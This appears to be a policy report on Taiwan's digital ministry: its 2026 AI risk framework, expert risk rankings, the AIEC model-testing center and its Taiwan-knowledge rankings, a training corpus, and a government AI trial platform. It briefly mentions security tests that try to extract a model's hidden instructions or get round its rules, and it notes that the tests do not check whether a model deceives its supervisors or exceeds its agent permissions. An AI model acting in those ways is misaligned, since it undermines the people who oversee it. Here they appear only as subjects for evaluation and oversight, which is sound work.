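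MODA held its opening meeting on 23 January, collected 38 valid questionnaires from experts and agencies by mid-February, and drafted the reports in four days. It planned for the cabinet to send them to the legislature on 20 March, three days before the deadline. Experts scored 18 situations from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact. MODA then multiplied each situation's two averages, so the highest possible score was 25.

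*AI 應用發展兒少影響評估報告* (2026) ranks deepfake fraud and blackmail as the top risk to children, with a score of 18.62, followed by algorithms that push certain content at children, with 18.06. In the human rights report, AI that makes cyberattacks easier ranks first with 19.11, ahead of illegal or harmful content and deepfakes. Deepfakes are among the top three risks in all three reports, which cover children, human rights and gender, according to 中央社.

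MODA describes these scores as the relative impressions of one group of experts at one time, so they should not be taken as measurements of how dangerous each situation is. It warns against comparing scores between reports and admits that it had too little time to hear properly from the people most affected, such as children and their caregivers. Overall scores were high, which limits what the rankings can show.

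Biased AI ranked only 14th of the 18 human rights situations in the March scores, with 14.87, partly because multiplying likelihood by impact favors common harms. The framework's July test does not use this multiplication, and its examples of serious harm include systematic discrimination in hiring. A ministry that set its priorities by the March scores alone would probably put hiring software far down its list, although the software would very likely be high-risk under the July test.

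The experts suggested that later rules cover companion chatbots for children, tools for making deepfakes, and automated grading in schools. MODA passed these suggestions on to the responsible ministries and stressed that they were not government policy.

### Deadlines and results so far

MODA sent the draft framework to the cabinet in March 2026, and it was published almost four months later. Meanwhile, Premier Cho Jung-tai set deadlines that depended partly on it. The Taipei Times reported that in May, Cho told government agencies at all levels to finish a risk assessment of their AI use by July and to adopt internal control rules within a year. Authorities that oversee businesses have until January 2028 to adopt measures to address AI risks in their fields.

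The July deadline left agencies at most 24 days to use the finished framework. They also had MODA's handbook on AI in the public sector, updated in February, which Tseng describes as covering impact assessments, internal controls and documentation. Still, it would have made more sense to publish the framework before setting the deadline.

Most sector-specific guidance is older than the framework. The Financial Supervisory Commission issued its guidelines on AI in finance in June 2024. The Ministry of Health and Welfare issued guidelines for medical institutions that use generative AI on 29 May 2026, less than six weeks before the framework came out. The National Communications Commission was still developing guidance for the media that summer. The two finished sets of guidelines may fit the framework well, but neither could have been based on its final version.

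The Ministry of Labor will probably be the first to publish guidance under the framework. On 6 October, Hou said that MODA and the labor ministry would issue guidelines on AI at work that month. The guidelines would cover recruitment, performance reviews, staff monitoring and the choice of whom to lay off, and would carry no penalties for now, 媒角抵加News reported. The ministries did not issue them in October. At a legislative hearing on 2 December, a labor ministry official gave a new date of 15 December, according to 報新聞's *薪資揭露修法草案年底前公布 勞動部AI指引12月中出爐* (2026).

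At the same hearing, the DPP legislator Lin Shu-fen warned that companies already use AI for the initial screening of job applicants, with opaque standards that could discriminate by race, sex or age. The labor minister, Hung Sun-han, replied that the guidelines would fit within the risk framework and that his ministry would keep revising them as the technology changed. If the ministry follows the framework's hiring example, it will have to treat at least some of this software as high-risk. The Act would then impose the duty to warn, even though the guidelines carry no penalties.

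## What does MODA do itself to test and supply AI?

MODA tests language models, collects Taiwanese text for training them, gives software firms some computing power, and runs a platform where government agencies can try AI tools. Private developers don't have to submit their models for testing. The published rankings measure models' knowledge of Taiwan, but not whether the models are dangerous.

### The AI Product and System Evaluation Center

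Audrey Tang opened the AI Product and System Evaluation Center (AIEC) on 6 December 2023, with language-model developers such as Meta and Microsoft present, according to Taipei Tech's *2023 Ministry of Digital Affairs launches AI product and system evaluation center* (2023). A policy committee designs the testing system, a technical group reviews the tests, and ADI issues the guidelines. The Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a large state-backed laboratory, and MODA's cybersecurity institute do the technical work.

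ADI made testing voluntary in its draft evaluation guidelines of March 2024. The guidelines apply to five industries that MODA oversees, including telecoms, cybersecurity and internet services. ADI recommended testing for high-risk language models and let the developers of less risky ones decide whether to test. It took its four risk levels from the European Union's draft AI Act, although MODA now contrasts its risk framework with European grading. ADI also copied the European ban on products with unacceptable risks, which it cannot enforce through voluntary guidelines.

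However, developers can't entirely avoid being ranked. According to MODA's transcript *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, Tang told AI companies in April 2024 that AIEC needed no permission to test a model whose weights anyone can download, although it preferred to have an agreement.

### How AIEC tests a language model

AIEC's software connects to a model, sends it prompts and checks the answers. The guidelines list ten criteria, but the 2024 draft has automated tests for only five.

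| Criterion | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Checks that the model uses Taiwanese vocabulary |
| Reliability | Has the model pick out the keywords of short texts and translate sentences with wrong or misplaced characters |
| Security | Enters text designed to extract hidden instructions or get around the model's rules |
| Privacy | Looks for identity card, telephone and credit card numbers in the answers |
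| Fairness | Changes a personal trait in a question, such as age or religion, and checks that the answer stays the same |

Tang gave the companies an example of an accuracy question. The model has to translate an English request for some potato, and should use 馬鈴薯, the word used in Taiwan, rather than 土豆, the usual word in China. AIEC planned to share a sample of such questions and keep the rest private, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers.

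The other five criteria are safety, explainability, resilience, transparency and accountability. Tang said that some criteria needed expert review or public input. Soon after the launch, Tang said that AIEC tested for a broader range of AI risks than any of its foreign counterparts, but this was true at most of the criteria it listed, not of the testing itself.

Even the safety criterion covers only harm to people, property or the environment when a product malfunctions. ADI gives factory and road trials as examples. The draft has no test of whether a model could deceive the people supervising it, exceed its permissions when working as an agent, or help someone build a weapon or break into a network. MODA added several of these dangers to its risk framework in 2026, under A4 and B6. The AI Basic Act makes MODA one of the suppliers of testing tools, but a sector authority assessing these dangers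 would need to get tests elsewhere.

Foreign institutes are the obvious source of such tests. Tang wanted AIEC's evaluations to meet the standards of the American and British AI safety institutes by 2025. *赴英國參訪國家量測基準中心（NPL）討論AI評測合作議題* (林 and 鍾, 2024) describes a visit by ADI officials to Britain's National Physical Laboratory and national standards body in March 2024. But MODA's best-known results since then have not been about these tests.

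### What the rankings measure

By 29 July 2026, AIEC had assessed 163 language models on their command of Traditional Chinese, understanding of Taiwanese society and grasp of "Taiwan values", according to 中央社's *林宜敬：AIEC以台灣觀點評測模型 主權AI可創造商機* (2026). The number had reached 188 when MODA published new results on 2 September. 吳 (2026), in *數發部台灣主權AI評測出爐 本土模型「雅婷智慧」奪第4*, lists the top three as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed by a Taiwanese model, Yating (雅婷智慧), in fourth place.

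AIEC takes its language and society questions from the Chinese and social studies papers of Taiwan's university entrance exam. The minister, Lin Yi-jing, said AIEC bases its values questions on issues where Taiwan's governing and opposition parties agree with each other but not with China. One example is the media's relationship with the government. The expected answer in Taiwan is that the media keep watch on the government, whereas in China they speak for it.

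Yating's result is good evidence for one part of MODA's policy, since it shows that a small firm can evidently build a cheap model that does nearly as well as the largest ones on questions about Taiwan. Yating's model has 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while Lin put each of the top three at more than a trillion.

The ranking is weaker evidence of general ability. *讓你的AI懂臺灣！數位發展部公布臺灣主權AI評測結果，攜手產官打造可信任AI生態系* (邱, 2026) reports that the exam papers come from the past five years. They are public, so some models probably saw the questions and answers in training. Surprisingly, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in 2025, was still third in September 2026. The most likely explanation is that the best models all score highly on a school exam, so small differences decide their order.

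Wang reports in *APMIC's Traditional Chinese model ACE-1 ranks in global top 5* that, after AIEC published an earlier ranking on 6 May 2026, the Taiwanese company APMIC announced that its ACE-1 model was in the top five overall and first on Taiwan values. In September, APMIC was in the top 20. The two rankings may cover different models, so this doesn't show that ACE-1 got worse.

Lin has said the evaluations help users understand the capabilities and risks of AI models, Taiwan News reported. They cover one real risk, that a model answers a Taiwanese user in fluent Traditional Chinese but applies another country's laws or political views. But a model could get full marks on all three measures and still give a criminal detailed help with a cyberattack. Buyers could easily miss this because AIEC also issues certificates. mashdigi's *APMIC ACE-1-24B passed the AIEC trustworthy test certification*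 shows how a company can present one as proof that its model is trustworthy.

### The citizen assemblies

Tang wanted the public to help define the criteria that software can't check. In 2023 MODA and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, held workshops in Taipei and Tainan. Participants also used Polis, an online tool for finding agreement among people who vote on one another's statements. Tang said the process produced principles for training the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine (TAIDE), the Traditional Chinese language model that the NSTC had begun in April 2023.

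The 2024 assembly was about information integrity, meaning whether people can rely on what they read and see online. MODA texted a survey to 200,000 people. It then selected participants from those who agreed to take part, using stratified random sampling, which matches a sample to the population on chosen traits. More than 450 people met online on 23 March in groups of about ten, with an automated moderator from Stanford University. About 120 of them were practitioners in the field, so the assembly was probably better informed than the public it was meant to represent.

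The participants wanted AI companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and to cite sources. They wanted platforms to suspend users who keep posting deceptive content, and makers of AI tools to add watermarks or digital signatures to their tools' output. They also asked the government to evaluate how well large platforms detect deception and to keep consulting the public.

MODA took these conclusions to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on 17 April 2024 and asked them to submit their models to AIEC. According to MODA, the companies responded positively. Meta supported labels but pointed out that AI-generated content isn't necessarily harmful. Google described YouTube's new rule that creators must disclose realistic AI content. That rule didn't result from the assembly, because Google had announced it in December 2023, three months before the assembly met.

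MODA could only make requests on the other points, but it had more power over large advertising platforms because it had become their competent authority that week. Tang promised to work with the platforms, starting with Meta, on criteria for judging how well they handle AI deception. Tang also hoped to hold at least two assemblies a year. By 2026, according to Lin, the values questions in AIEC's test depended on agreement between political parties. Lin's description did not mention an assembly.

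### The dispute over TAIDE's training data

The Control Yuan (監察院), the state watchdog, began looking into language models after October 2023, when Academia Sinica withdrew a model that had used training data from China and produced disputed answers. In an April 2025 report, it found MODA negligent over training data and criticized the cabinet for poor coordination.

TAIDE's developers had used only 58 datasets from the public sector. Only two were available in full on MODA's open-data platform: a finance ministry dictionary and a guide to tourist sights in Tainan. The team had to ask agencies one at a time for the rest. The state-funded Central News Agency wanted payment, while ETtoday, a private news site, offered its articles for free.

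MODA tried to help by giving the team about 1,692 datasets after a meeting in August 2023, but the team used none of them. MODA didn't know what had happened to the data, and the NSTC had given the ministry little feedback.

The ministry said in its defense that the platform exists to list agencies' data for general use, and that it doesn't collect or process data for particular users. Agencies keep the files themselves. They also prefer to release tables, because checking who owns the copyright in a text takes a lot of work. MODA suggested that developers start with government websites that had waived their copyright. The Control Yuan found that only four of 186 sites had done so, and three of those belonged to MODA and its agencies.

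The platform was of little use to TAIDE because most of its more than 50,000 datasets are figures and lists, which the NSTC said were unsuitable for a model that writes text. But this doesn't excuse MODA. Data governance is one of its legal duties, so it should have found out what kind of data the developers needed. The NSTC deserves some of the blame too, because it knew that the 1,692 datasets were no use to TAIDE and could have told MODA.

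### A corpus, and a law without penalties

In December 2024 Lin, then deputy minister, told the investigators that MODA was drafting a law to make it easier for agencies to release data. Users would pay nothing, and officials who released data would be protected from liability. Lin conceded that the law would have no penalties, and the Control Yuan doubted that the government could use it effectively to make agencies release data. MODA presented the draft Act on Promoting Data Innovation and Utilization (促進資料創新利用發展條例) on 15 July 2025, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan's digital ministry unveils AI language database plan* (2025).

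The ministry supplies a shared collection of text for training AI, the Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus. In June 2025 the government expected to release it within a month, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan to release sovereign AI language dataset within month* (2025), but it did not go online until 24 December. MODA's *Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Goes Online* reports that it launched with 600 million tokens in more than 2,000 datasets from over 200 government agencies.

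Developers in Taiwan and abroad can apply to use it. MODA and the government's Intellectual Property Office wrote standard license terms so developers no longer have to negotiate with each agency as TAIDE's team did. These terms may be more valuable than the text because they directly address the problem the Control Yuan described.

The corpus grew slowly at first, and held a little over 1.5 billion tokens when MODA added 20 million tokens of Hakka, one of Taiwan's national languages. By December 2026 it had reached 6.5 billion tokens in more than 8,000 datasets, according to 蕃新聞's *台灣主權AI語料庫近一年成長逾10倍 規模達65億Tokens* (2026).

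MODA describes this as more than tenfold growth, which is correct but a little flattering. The environment ministry supplied about 3.5 billion of the tokens, mostly research on water quality, climate and environmental protection. Without them, the corpus would have grown about fivefold. This research teaches a model about Taiwan's environment, but not much about how people talk. Transcripts of Taiwanese-language programs from public television are probably more useful per token for teaching it that.

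Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so 6.5 billion is far too few to build one from scratch, but it is enough to adapt an existing model to Taiwan. The developer community Twinkle AI has already trained a small language model on the text, and APMIC has used the text for a Traditional Chinese model with applications in law, cybersecurity and finance.

### A trial platform and computing power

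On 31 March 2026 MODA opened TryAI, a platform where central government agencies can test AI tools before buying them. It offers 32 language models, including ChatGPT, Gemini and TAIDE, and about 20 ready-made tools for jobs such as drafting documents. Each agency gets 100 accounts and a limited number of tokens. Agencies can then buy the tools they want through a joint government contract.

AIEC's tests have their clearest practical effect on MODA's own trial platform, where MODA can refuse a model, unlike on the open market. MODA's *Government AI Trial Platform (TryAI)* states that AIEC evaluates all models on the platform and that models from China are banned.

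More than 30 agencies were using TryAI when MODA reported its early results. The health ministry had cut the work of preparing meeting minutes from 30–40 hours to six, but MODA did not report how accurate the minutes were. Agencies can earn extra tokens by sharing successful cases, so the published examples are likely to be better than average.

MODA's computing program is smaller. In 2024, 60 firms used ADI's pool of 40 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work), according to a MODA project review. The firms built products such as a flood prediction system and an interpreter between Taiwanese and Indonesian, and 22 of them adapted TAIDE. The program's main measure of success was the number of firms it reached until MODA, in a later review, recommended better tracking of results, such as whether firms put their products into use or sell them.

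In September 2026 MODA launched a project for private companies to build AI computing centers, with a target of more than 10,000 GPUs. The target is 250 times the size of ADI's 2024 pool. The NSTC is responsible for the government's own large supercomputers and aims to bring Taiwan to 480 petaflops (a measure of computing speed) by 2029, up from 104 in November 2024.

### Promoting products and judging them

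ADI's job is to help Taiwan's software firms grow, and it also runs the system that ranks their products against foreign ones. MODA makes little effort to separate the two roles. It published the September rankings at an event where local firms talked about their products, and said it wanted them to export what they had built. ADI promised to use evaluation to build trust and to use that trust to promote products.

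The roles overlap closely in the case of APMIC. It trains models on MODA's corpus, AIEC ranks and certifies those models, and APMIC executives spoke at MODA's events in September and December. This overlap gives MODA a reason to prefer tests that local firms pass, although none of it is improper and a small country may have few other organizations able to do the testing.

According to meishijournal's *台灣AIEC評測中心42款模型實測指南*, ITRI runs the formal tests with confidential questions, and the cybersecurity institute checks the reports before issuing certificates. The guide is not very reliable, since it dates results for GPT-5 to 2024, a year before OpenAI released the model. The arrangement it describes would keep one institute from both testing and certifying a product, but it wouldn't make either institute independent of MODA, because both helped produce ADI's guidelines and MODA oversees the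 cybersecurity institute.

The results are more reassuring, since American companies took the first three places in September. AIEC clearly isn't putting local products on top regardless of their answers. ADI also plans to have other ministries supply the laws and specialist knowledge for tests in their fields, which would reduce its control over the questions. Bias is more likely to come from the choice of what to test. A ranking based on knowledge of Taiwan suits firms that specialize in Taiwan, and MODA would gain little commercially by adding tests for dangerous capabilities.

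Private testing laboratories, which Tang planned to introduce from 2025, would help if they could choose their own tests and publish bad results. They would matter most when a sector authority uses AIEC's tools to decide whether a local company's product is high-risk, because MODA would then be advising on the decision, supplying the test and promoting the company.
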